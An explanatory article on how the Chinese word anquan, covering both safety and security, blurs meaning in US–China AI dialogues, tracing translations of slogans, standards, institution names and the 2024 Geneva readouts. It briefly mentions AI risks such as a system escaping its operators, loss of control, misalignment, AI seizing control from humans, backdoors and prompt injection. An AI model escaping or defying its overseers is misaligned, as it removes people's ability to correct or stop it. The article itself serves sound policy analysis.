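# The Chinese word anquan and the meanings of safety and security in US–China dialogues on AI risk

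## One Chinese word for safety and security

Anquan (安全) is the everyday Chinese word for both safety and security. It appears in the slogan "safety comes first", in the heading of safety instructions and in the term for a security check, and listeners work out from the context whether the danger is a hazard or an attacker. This difference from English now matters in diplomacy because the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have begun to discuss the technology's dangers.

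Experts from the two countries have met to discuss AI risk since 2019, and their governments held a first official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026 the governments announced a new dialogue and agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Such an incident might be a system escaping its operators, hackers stealing a model, or a power grid attack planned with AI. A Chinese speaker can call all of these anquan problems, while an English speaker would probably divide them between safety and security. The talks are private, so outsiders have only short official summaries, some participants' recollections and papers released by unofficial groups. Any judgement of how much misunderstanding the word itself has caused therefore rests partly on inference.

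### What the word covers

The two characters mean roughly "calm" and "whole", and Wiktionary's entry *安全* translates the word as "safe; secure" when it is an adjective and "safety; security" when it is a noun. The overlap does little harm in daily life. It causes engineers more trouble, according to Zhao (2026) in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All anquan Is the Same"), a proposal from Wuhan University's School of Cyber Science and Engineering. Zhao argues that Chinese researchers have no easy and lasting way to write down the difference in titles, keywords, requirements and checklists, so they must explain it each time, though Zhao does not think they confuse the two ideas. For example, the cameras and software a car uses to perceive the road may fail because they perform badly in some conditions, or because an intruder has tampered with their data. Chinese engineers call both an anquan risk (安全风险).

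Zhao also describes a hypothetical review of a self-driving car. The developers argue that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and changes a setting in the car's perception system. If the paperwork uses only the term "anquan problem", reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete without asking who might attack the car, or how.

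As a remedy, Zhao proposes keeping anquan for safety and using anbao (安保), a word for guarding and protection, for security. Chinese diplomats in Peru already use anbao for an arrangement with the national police, and nuclear specialists have a separate Chinese term for nuclear security. Zhao would not change the names of existing laws and standards, and concedes that settled usage is the best argument against the proposal.

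### Accident and attack in English

English speakers can mark the difference by choosing "safety" or "security", though they often don't. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the harm is intended. It defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, even when inputs, goals or conditions are uncertain, and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

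They illustrate this with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number *S* = CRC(*m*) that she computes from the message and Bob recomputes on arrival. The checksum catches accidental errors but not changes by Eve, who alters the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that Eve does not have. In both cases Bob is checking whether he received the message Alice sent, but Alice needs a different tool for each.

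Zhao borrows another test from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings and security concerns the harm its surroundings do to the system. This test gives the same result as the test of intention for a brake failure or a stolen model, but it may not for misuse. If someone asks an ordinary chatbot for help making a poison, the test of intention suggests a security problem, because the person acts on purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby's test suggests a safety problem, because the person has not attacked the chatbot and the harm goes from the system into the world.

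Usage is therefore loose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as labour market disruption, under the one heading of safety. Governments have also changed their terms. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, giving more prominence to national security and crime. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), takes "safety" to imply a danger that countries share and "security" to imply an advantage that one of them seeks. This is one essayist's reading of American policy, but it suggests why a translator's choice between the two words can change a sentence's tone as well as its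 subject.

Narrower terms avoid much of this:

- AI safety, in the strict sense, means preventing harm from an AI system's own failures. AI security means protecting AI systems, and people, against deliberate attackers.
- Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended.
- Misuse means that a person or a state uses an AI system to do harm. The system may work exactly as designed.
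- Loss of control, in Chinese shikong (失控), means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment may lead to it, but a misaligned system that its operators can still switch off is not out of control.

Chinese writers use equivalents of these terms. In a 2026 article on the renewed talks, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing adopted the *International AI Safety Report*'s three categories: misuse (滥用), malfunction (失灵) and systemic risk (系统性风险). Chinese speakers can therefore distinguish misuse from malfunction, but the general term *anquan* is ambiguous.

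### Compounds that narrow the word

Chinese speakers usually make anquan more precise by putting another noun in front of it.

| Chinese | Pronunciation | Usual English | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 功能安全 | gongneng anquan | functional safety | Harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems, for example in cars |
| 网络安全 | wangluo anquan | cybersecurity | Defence of networks and data against intruders |
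| 数据安全 | shuju anquan | data security | Protection of data |
| 国家安全 | guojia anquan | national security or state security | Protection of a state and its political order against threats |
| 人工智能安全 | rengong zhineng anquan | AI safety, AI security, or both | Open until the context settles it |

In most of these terms, listeners can tell from the noun before anquan what kind of danger is meant. They can't tell from "artificial intelligence", because AI can be either the thing that needs protection or the source of the danger. The grammar doesn't show which, since the noun before anquan can have either role. Cybersecurity means protecting the network, for example, while food safety, which is also anquan, means protecting people from unsafe food.

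A Chinese draft standard for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, uses the word *anquan* twice in its title. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rendered it once as "cybersecurity", where the preceding noun made the meaning clear, and once as "safety", where they had to choose between "safety" and "security". They add in an introductory note that the draft deals mainly with content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power, which few American engineers would guess from the word "safety".

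Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, explains in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that 人工智能安全 can mean either AI safety or AI security. It uses "safety" for harmful consequences of AI systems, including misuse as well as accidents, and "security" for attacks on the systems themselves, including theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Where the context doesn't show which is meant, Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security", as does Sheehan (2024) in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. Some Chinese scholars keep the two together even in English. Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, treat "security and safety" as a unit and abbreviate it to SS.

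Chinese regulators also use anquan to cover political content, which neither of Concordia AI's readings includes. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, examined standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards require developers to guard against 31 "main anquan risks" (主要安全风险). Some of these match international practice, but violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. Colville concludes that a Chinese company's pledge on AI anquan (人工智能安全) may put political security first. The standards support this conclusion for products that companies launch in China, but they are weaker evidence of what a Chinese scientist means by the same phrase at a meeting about loss of control over AI.

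### The holistic national security concept

The word may mean even more to an official, because the Chinese government defines national security very broadly. Xi Jinping, China's leader, set out the "holistic national security concept" (总体国家安全观) in a speech on 15 April 2014, which appeared in official English as *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021). Translators also call the concept "comprehensive", "overall" or "total". According to Center for Strategic Translation's *Total National Security Paradigm*, Xi told officials to attend to both "traditional" threats, meaning foreign armies and loss of territory, and "non-traditional" ones that armies cannot deal with. The kinds of anquan he listed included political, military, economic, cultural, technological, information, ecological and resource security.

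The National Security Law of 2015 follows the same pattern. Its definition of guojia anquan (national security) covers the state's power to govern, its sovereignty and territory, the welfare of the people, sustainable development and "other major national interests". Hellström (2025) notes in Decoding China's *Security* that the law also ties the state to Communist Party leadership, and argues that guojia anquan ultimately means security for the Party.

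This affects how Chinese and American officials discuss computer chips and the speed of AI development. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, counts technological self-reliance and better defences against foreign sanctions among the ways to advance national security. A Chinese official who shares this view can raise American limits on chip exports as a matter of AI anquan, but an American who came to discuss accidents will feel that the subject has changed. Sheehan reports that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often repeat a Party saying that failure to develop is the greatest threat to anquan. Anquan can therefore also be a reason to build AI faster, while "AI safety" in English usually comes up as a reason for caution.

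Americans also stretch the meaning of "national security", and Washington cites it to defend its chip controls. But an American official who moves from discussing a malfunctioning model to discussing rivalry with China normally has to switch from "safety" to "security", and the listener notices, whereas a Chinese official can use *anquan* for both.

### Meetings and their records

Official talks, or Track I, are meetings between governments. In a Track II dialogue, experts and former officials meet unofficially and do not speak for their governments; Track 1.5 adds serving officials who attend in a private capacity. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes Track II as a place to test ideas, sometimes before governments have settled their own positions. Participants' remarks are evidence of how informed people think, but only indirect evidence of policy. After a closed official meeting, each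 government may publish a summary, called a readout. Each side chooses its own wording, so the two readouts may not match.

The longest-running channel on AI is the Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University began in October 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. AI also comes up in broader forums, such as the Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy. Its eighth round, held in Beijing in October 2025, produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, and a dialogue between them was announced in May 2026. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (2026) cites Concordia AI's count of twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West.

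### One sentence, four agendas

Suppose a Chinese readout contained this invented but ordinary sentence: 双方就人工智能安全风险交换了意见. Word for word, the two sides exchanged views on "artificial intelligence anquan risk". A translator could put the quoted phrase into English in at least four ways.

An American who heard "AI safety risks" would expect to discuss misalignment, loss of control and the testing of models before release, and would want scientists who evaluate advanced systems in the room. American experts raise similar topics in Track II meetings, according to *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, which a participant wrote for Geopolitechs in May 2026.

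The phrase "AI security risks" suggests stolen weights, poisoned training data and break-ins at data centres. An American agency would probably send cybersecurity staff to talks on these risks, and they would be wary of telling a rival how American companies protect their models.

"AI safety and security risks" is the cautious translation because it includes both meanings of anquan. But it doesn't show whether the two sides discussed safety, security or both, so a reader in Washington could think the talks covered both when they covered only one.

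The Chinese phrase can also be translated as "risks that AI poses to security", since it has no preposition to show whether the risk is to AI or from it. An American reading this translation would think of weapons, military decisions and terrorists with capable models. A Chinese official could also accept it, but have political content or dependence on foreign chips in mind.

The Chinese text is identical in all four cases, so two honest people could leave the same meeting with different ideas of what it was about. Drafters could prevent this by using a more precise noun. If they replaced anquan with shikong, the phrase would mean the risk of losing control of AI and hardly anything else. They may keep the general word out of habit or because they want wording that commits nobody, and readers cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

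Even a good translation does not guarantee that the two sides want the same thing. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, points to Xi's call in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", and warns that such words may refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology from foreign threats. Sheehan had noticed the same problem in an older slogan of Party leaders, that AI should be anquan, reliable and controllable. For years, he found, the context suggested that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over AI rather than the technical safety of the systems.

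## How anquan is put into English in official and expert texts

The slogan that Sheehan studied, 安全、可靠、可控 (anquan, reliable and controllable), appears in English as both "safe, reliable, and controllable" and "secure, reliable, manageable". An American who sees only one version may take "safe" or "secure" as a deliberate statement of Chinese policy. Comparison with the Chinese usually suggests that the choice of adjective depends on which office translated the text or which earlier document the translator copied.

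### Who chooses the word

Unless a Chinese speaker uses a narrower term such as shikong (loss of control), the interpreter has a few seconds to choose between "safety" and "security" and can seldom stop a meeting to ask which is meant. The interpreter has to go by the topic, and would naturally choose "safety" after a discussion of how laboratories test their models and "security" after a complaint about chip exports.

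If the guess is wrong, the American delegate answers a point that nobody made. The Chinese delegates may not notice, because the interpreter will normally translate both "safety" and "security" as anquan.

Translators of published texts have more time to look up how a ministry previously translated the same phrase, and they often have to follow that translation. Editors may also change the wording. In February 2025 the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, edited and published the English text of a speech by Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. CISS's notice of the article gives its title in both languages, with 人工智能安全合作 (cooperation on AI anquan) as "Cooperation for AI safety". Outsiders cannot tell whether Fu, a translator or the newspaper chose "safety".

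Readers then translate the English terms back, often without thinking about it. A Chinese official checking an English draft will find that "AI safety" and "AI security" both correspond to 人工智能安全, and so will accept either. An American analyst who reads "security" in an official translation may assume that the Chinese original uses a word that means only security, but it usually doesn't.

The comparisons below all come from written texts, so they are good evidence of translators' habits but only a rough guide to what interpreters said in meetings.

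### Five English versions of one slogan

In June 2019 an expert committee under China's national AI plan issued eight principles for responsible AI. In the Chinese text, the committee called for AI that is 安全可靠可控, the shortest form of the slogan. The Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), published an English version with the nouns "safety, reliability and controllability". Stanford University's translators translated 安全 as "safe/secure" in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'*.

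Chinese diplomats have tended to prefer "secure". They used it in the People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which they submitted to a United Nations expert group, and in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's main proposal for international AI rules. "Safe" appears again in a passage from a 2025 Chinese government framework that Tsinghua researchers quote in Chinese and English in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

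| Year | English version | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 安全可靠可控 | safety, reliability and controllability |
| 2019 | DigiChina | 安全可靠可控 | safe/secure, reliable, and controllable |
| 2022 | People's Republic of China, UN paper | 安全、可靠、可控 | secure, reliable, manageable |
| 2023 | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs | 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 | more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable |
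| 2025 | CISS, quoting the framework | 安全、可靠、可控 | safe, reliable, and controllable |

The Chinese wording barely changed between 2019 and 2025, but someone who read only the official English could conclude that China's concern shifted from safety in 2019 to security in 2022 and back to safety by 2025.

House style probably explains part of the variation. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls "AI-related security governance" a common challenge, and the 2022 UN paper repeats the sentence. But official English doesn't always use "security". The state news agency, Xinhua (2022), reported that China's disarmament ambassador called for "safe, reliable, controllable" AI in Geneva in November 2022, three months after the UN paper. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global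 AI Governance* (2024) also uses "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness".

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the English version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) itself, so the choice of English words is its own. The title and most of the headings use "safety", but the first principle is a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", with equal emphasis on "development and security". Two lines later, the text returns to "safety" in the phrase "AI safety risks".

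The committee wrote the framework to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, and took the first principle from it. The Initiative's Chinese text has the phrase 共同、综合、合作、可持续的安全观, which the foreign ministry translates as a vision of "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". Chinese diplomats had used the same English in the 2022 UN paper, in a sentence recommending the Global Security Initiative, Beijing's programme for international security in general. Translating the phrase as "sustainable safety" would have hidden the reference. Because "security" here is quoted from Chinese diplomacy, it shows little about how the committee thinks about AI.

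In the rest of the document, TC260 mostly keeps "security" for established compounds, such as data security and national security, and uses "safety" for AI risks in general. The English title therefore suggests the work of an AI safety institute, but the contents are as broad as anquan. Under "AI's inherent safety risks", the committee lists the theft of a model's parameters, hidden backdoors and attacks with misleading inputs, all of which are AI security problems in the strict sense. The same heading covers the risk that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. The risk that AI might seize control from humans appears later, among the ethical risks of AI applications.

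Chinese journalists did not all follow the committee's English. Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), which appeared on the central government's website a day after the release, used "security" in the headline and described a "safe, reliable, fair and transparent" environment in the last paragraph. The next day, Qiu's *Governance framework promotes AI security* (2024), in *China Daily*, described a "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" environment. An American searching that week's news for Chinese work on "AI safety" could easily have missed both articles.

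Usage seems to have become more consistent with version 2.0, released in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European standards project in China, the committee issued this version in Chinese and English together. By November, China Daily was using the official title. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025), a short summary on a digital policy website, still uses "security", but the words "ChatGPT said:" appear above its first paragraph, so the word probably came from a chatbot.

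The passages of version 2.0 that CISS quotes follow the same pattern. Anquan is "safe" or "safety" when it describes AI, but in a warning about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons 和平安全 becomes "peace and security", the set phrase in English. One measure, 安全护栏, appears as "safety guardrails", although an American company might well give part of this work to its security team. The guardrails' purpose includes blocking data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads.

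### "Safely" and "secure" in one glossary

Tsinghua's experts used both "safely" and "secure" to describe the same kind of weapon in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary they compiled for their dialogue with Brookings. Entry 2 describes acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that people can use "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably". Entry 6 describes the aim of regulation as weapons that are "secure, reliable, manageable". A weapons engineer would read these as two requirements, because a weapon is used safely if it does not go off by accident or hit the wrong people, and is secure if it resists theft, hacking and unauthorised use.

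The Chinese edition of the glossary uses anquan in both entry 2 (安全、可信、可靠、可控地使用) and entry 6 (安全、可靠、可控). The English translation of 可控 ("controllable") also changes, from "controllably" in one entry to "manageable" in the other.

The footnotes show how this happened. Both entries draw on China's 2022 UN paper, but entry 6 cites the English version and copies it, including the misprint "Parities" for "Parties". Entry 2 cites the Chinese version, which someone evidently translated afresh. China's English version has "secure, credible, reliable and manageable" in the corresponding passage. The new translation also uses "irreversibility" for a feature of unacceptable weapons that China's English version calls "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. The compilers therefore probably did not mean to distinguish safe weapons from secure ones.

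The diplomats' English text was at first a translation. An English version dated July 2022 is labelled "Unofficial Translation". The numbered UN document of 9 August opens with the same paragraph but has no such label and is marked "English only". A Chinese version exists on another UN page, but a delegate who reads only the numbered document sees "secure" and no sign that the Chinese could also be translated as "safe".

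### "Ensuring social security"

Under the CISS glossary's entry on trustworthy AI, AI must develop "on the premise of ensuring social security". In English, social security means pensions and benefits, and in the United States it is the name of the federal pension programme. A reader might conclude that the Chinese experts were worried about workers losing their jobs to AI.

The glossary's Chinese phrase is 保障社会安全, which means to ensure the anquan of society and does not refer to welfare benefits. The usual Chinese term for a welfare system is 社会保障 (shehui baozhang), which does not contain anquan. Both phrases contain baozhang, which means "ensure" in the glossary's phrase, so even someone who knows a little Chinese could confuse the two.

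A footnote to the entry names the Global AI Governance Initiative as a source. The English clause matches the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs text word for word, and the Chinese clause matches the Initiative's Chinese, so the glossary copied an official translation rather than introducing its own mistake. The Chinese phrase had already appeared in the 2019 principles, just before a call to avoid misuse of AI and prohibit its abuse. DigiChina translates it there as "safeguarding societal security", which is clumsy but does not suggest pensions.

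"The safety of society" would be a plainer translation of societal anquan, but it makes the idea sound too narrow. Xi's list of national security concerns includes societal anquan. Under the heading "economic and social security risks", TC260 describes AI systems that hallucinate, make wrong decisions or break down in finance, energy, telecommunications and transport. The resulting harms range from personal injury and loss of property to threats to "socioeconomic security and stability". They could include a self-driving car crash or public disorder after a failure in the banking system.

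The phrase is still in use. In November 2025, China again submitted the Initiative's Chinese text to a UN commission, in its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

### Names in two languages

The name of China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes has a different emphasis in English and Chinese. A group of universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the body in Paris in February 2025 as the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and anquan Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, omits "research" and uses "association" instead of "network".

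*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that the founders may have put safety first for foreign audiences while keeping development first at home. That would fit the circumstances, since the association mainly represents China abroad and its website seemed to exist only in English in mid-2025. Fu Ying used the Chinese name in Paris when asked why China had no AI safety institute, according to CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025).

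Each name may also simply follow the habit of its language, an explanation that is less calculated than the first but compatible with it. "Development and anquan" is a stock pair in Chinese policy writing, in that order, and the Initiative calls for equal emphasis on 发展和安全. English speakers already knew the term "AI safety institute". Singer and colleagues report that Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 titled "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal English version of the Chinese name. Somebody therefore changed the order before the launch, but the reason is not on record.

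"Association" was not quite settled either. Fu's English article uses "Network", and Singer and colleagues think the founders may have chosen "Association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States then led.

The document that the association handed out in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages, contains a translation slip that may matter more than the name. The English version translates 安全技术 (anquan technology) as "AI safety technologies" in the third of its six points, but uses "security" for the same two words in the fifth, which proposes "international AI security research networks" and the exchange of "security research". American officials were already wary of technical cooperation with China, and would probably be even warier of exchanging security research. "Safety research" would have been equally accurate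 and more welcome to them.

The two names of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue differ in the adjective before "security", not in the translation of anquan. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published on 5 April 2024, the subject is AI "in national security". A day later Tsinghua published CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). In Chinese the two adjectives differ by only one character, 国家 (national) and 国际 (international), but they refer to different subjects. An American can discuss national security with foreigners in terms of weapons and military decisions. The Chinese term also covers the Party's hold on power, which a Chinese institute would hardly offer to discuss with Americans. That may be why Tsinghua chose "international", though neither institution gives a reason.

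The two reports also use "security" differently in the text. Brookings applies it mainly to military systems, and calls for "safety measures" against other risks of advanced AI. CISS lists "potential security risks" that include unpredictable behaviour by self-learning systems, biased algorithms, and terrorists with access to AI. An American specialist would class unpredictable behaviour as a safety problem and might not call biased algorithms a security matter.

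### "Secure" in Chinese

Translators who work from English have the opposite problem, because "safe" and "secure" can both be translated as anquan. American officials have often called for AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", a phrase in the title of President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. To avoid repeating anquan, a translator has to choose a different word for one of the first two adjectives or merge them.

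A Chinese bulletin from CISS previews the November 2024 meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in the United States. It describes the aim as AI development that is 安全、可靠和值得信赖 (anquan, reliable and worthy of trust). The bulletin does not quote any English, but this is very probably a translation of the American formula "safe, secure, and trustworthy", with anquan for "safe" and kekao (可靠, reliable) for "secure".

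Reliability is a different quality, since a model that gives the same good answer every time is reliable even if its weights are easy to steal. Some of the lost meaning may survive for specialists, because Tsinghua's own glossary counts a degree of resistance to malicious attack as part of reliability. General readers would not expect the word to include this. They might also notice that the American phrase now opens with the same two words as the Chinese slogan, and think the two governments are closer than they are.

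The Chinese phrase translates back into English as "safe, reliable and trustworthy" or, in the foreign ministry's usual style, "secure, reliable and trustworthy", so the translation loses either security or safety.

The distinction between safety and security is also lost in the Chinese names of institutions. The bulletin calls an AI safety institute a 人工智能安全研究所, which is also the most natural translation of "AI Security Institute". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the Chinese name could therefore have stayed the same. To show the difference, a Chinese journalist would have had to print the English or use a rarer word, such as Zhao's anbao.

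### "Safety and security"

Translators can use one English word for *anquan* throughout instead of choosing in each sentence. Concordia AI does this in its newsletter, where it generally writes "AI safety" even when the subject is national security. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes an essay on "AI safety" from a think tank with close ties to China's security authorities. One of the risks in the essay is that China might develop AI more slowly than other countries. The translation is consistent, but it stretches the English term to include falling behind other countries.

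Other translators write "safety and security". TC260 does so in one section of its framework, under the heading "Safety and security risks", and then goes back to "safety risks". It never sorts its risks into the two kinds, though a careful reader may expect it to. The World Internet Conference uses only "safety" in the English title of its report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, but in the preface it promises a system that "ensures safety and security".

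The doublet "safety and security" only leaves the subject vague in a readout, but in a promise it can cause a dispute, because "and" in English normally joins two separate things. Suppose a Chinese text commits both governments to share research on AI anquan, and the English version says "AI safety and security". American officials could cite the English text and expect research on both accidents and attacks, while their Chinese counterparts could cite the Chinese text and believe that handing over a study of accidents kept the whole promise.

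DigiChina uses a slash instead, as do Singer and colleagues and Sheehan, who writes "AI safety/security". The slash is ugly and would look out of place in a treaty, but it shows readers that both English words translate a single Chinese one. Putting anquan in brackets after the chosen English word has the same effect. Interpreters can't use either method, so they can only say both words or stop to ask the speaker which one is meant.

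## The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the only official talks on AI during Joe Biden's presidency. They issued no joint statement, and even the Chinese summary records little agreement beyond the view that AI brings both opportunities and risks. Attendees later complained that the Americans had come to discuss runaway AI, while the Chinese delegates soon turned to export controls. The published texts and later recollections point more to a disagreement about the purpose of the meeting than to a misunderstanding over anquan, which means both safety and security.

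### The promise at Woodside

The talks came out of a summit between Biden and Xi on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, south of San Francisco. American documents call it the Woodside summit and Chinese ones the San Francisco summit. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two leaders saw a need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks.

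The Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), also mentions the talks, listing "China-U.S. government talks on AI" and a working group on narcotics as examples of "dialogue and cooperation". It does not mention risk or safety in connection with AI. In the same text, Xi names AI and climate change as emerging areas of common interest, and complains that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions hurt China's legitimate interests.

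The ministry left out the phrase "AI safety" rather than rendering it another way, so translation cannot explain this difference. An American official could go to the next meeting believing that the leaders had promised talks on safety, while a Chinese official could believe that they had promised cooperation on AI. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted at the time that both the form and the substance of the talks were unclear.

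### The briefing before the talks

American officials previewed the Geneva meeting on a call with reporters on 10 May, on condition of anonymity. One of them said, "We're focused on how both sides define risk and safety here" (Dou 2024, *Washington Post*). Each side would also explain how it dealt with the risks at home, according to Han (2024).

It made sense for the two governments to compare definitions, because their languages divide the subject differently. On the same call, though, the American officials used their own terms in more than one sense. One said that the talks would focus on "risk and safety", on advanced systems and on "the technical risks of AI", which sounds like AI safety in the strict sense. But the official also said that the delegation would object to China's use of AI in its civilian, military and national security sectors, which in many cases "undermines both US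 and allied national security".

The official then said that Washington had taken "targeted actions to address those risks", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024). This probably referred to the limits on chip exports and investment. "Risks" therefore covered both failures of advanced models and effective Chinese military models, much as anquan covers both safety and security.

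A second official described the meeting as part of a long American history of engaging with competitors on "global safety and security", and compared it with Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Han also reports that the official saw the talks as a way to get other countries to take the American approach to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI more seriously, because they would see Washington talking to Beijing about safety.

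Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported that the officials ruled out joint research on advanced AI and said American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". Washington thus meant to raise the national security harm it saw in Chinese AI, but not to negotiate the measures it had taken in response. At Woodside, Chinese officials had already called those measures harmful, so they were likely to raise them again in Geneva.

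The two governments announced the meeting in different terms. The White House announced "talks on artificial intelligence (AI) risk and safety". The Chinese foreign ministry announced the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Both sides had agreed that it would cover "technological risks of AI, global governance and other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

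The last item in the Chinese list is almost the same as a phrase used by one of the American officials, who had told reporters that the talks would be a chance to communicate "respective areas of concern". The two sides had probably agreed in advance to let each raise its own grievances. If so, the Chinese complaint about export controls was implicitly on the agenda.

### The two readouts

Both governments published summaries on 15 May. The Chinese summary appeared on the WeChat account of the foreign ministry department that handles relations with North America and Oceania. Geopolitechs (2024) translated it in full, and the Chinese government's website carried a shorter English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The table compares these two English texts with the White House readout.

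| | United States | China, in English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the meeting | A meeting "to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) risk and safety" | "First meeting of the inter-governmental dialogue" on AI |
| Stated subject | Each side's approach to "AI safety and risk management" | The risks of AI, global governance and other issues of concern |
| "Safe" and "safety" | "Safety" three times, "safe" once | "Safe" once, in "beneficial, safe and fair" |
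| "Secure" and "security" | "Secure" once; "security" only in an official's job title | "Security" only in the name of the US National Security Council |
| Complaint | "The misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" in the field of AI |
| What should follow | Open lines of communication and a global consensus on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations as the main channel |

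Anquan hardly appears in the Chinese account. It is almost certainly the word translated as "safe" in "beneficial, safe and fair", a general description of what China wants from AI. The ministry called the subject of the meeting "risks", so the dispute over whether Beijing meant safety or security by AI anquan does not apply to the title or the agenda.

Washington used "safety" in all three paragraphs of its readout, but the only complaint it reported was about misuse of AI by the Chinese state. Keaten and Chan (2024) note in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the White House spokesperson did not explain what the misuse was. Judging by the briefing, the US delegation probably meant military and security uses, so the complaint was more about national security than about accidents or loss of control.

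Beijing complained about access to technology. In its readout, the ministry protested directly against the restrictions, without presenting the issue as a matter of national security. A Chinese delegate could bring up chips under "issues of respective concern" without relying on the broad meaning of anquan.

The American text left out China's complaint about export controls, and the Chinese text left out the US accusation that China was misusing AI.

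Each side also described the Woodside promise in a way that suited it. Beijing reported a renewed commitment to the "important consensus" of the two presidents, without saying what the consensus was. The White House had not mentioned experts in its November readout, but in May it wrote that the leaders had seen a need to bring together "government experts" on the risks of advanced AI, which made the American version of the promise more technical.

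### What the translations changed

The English versions of the Chinese readout also differ on points unrelated to anquan. Geopolitechs translates one phrase as "other issues of mutual concern". The official English has "other issues of concern", and the version quoted in Zhang (2024), *China and US take measures to raise awareness on AI governance*, for *China Daily* has issues "of their own concern". "Mutual" implies that both sides share the concerns, whereas issues "of their own concern" may worry only one side. The second reading fits both Xinhua's "respective concern" and the complaints that followed, so "mutual" is probably a slip. It makes the meeting sound more harmonious than the ministry did.

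The name of the main subject also varies between "risks of AI", "risks of artificial intelligence technology" and "AI science and technology risks". The Chinese wording probably includes keji (科技), an everyday word for science and technology together. An American who had heard about "technical risks" at the briefing would expect faults inside AI systems. "Science and technology risks" is broader, and might include the spread of the technology or the danger of being cut off from it.

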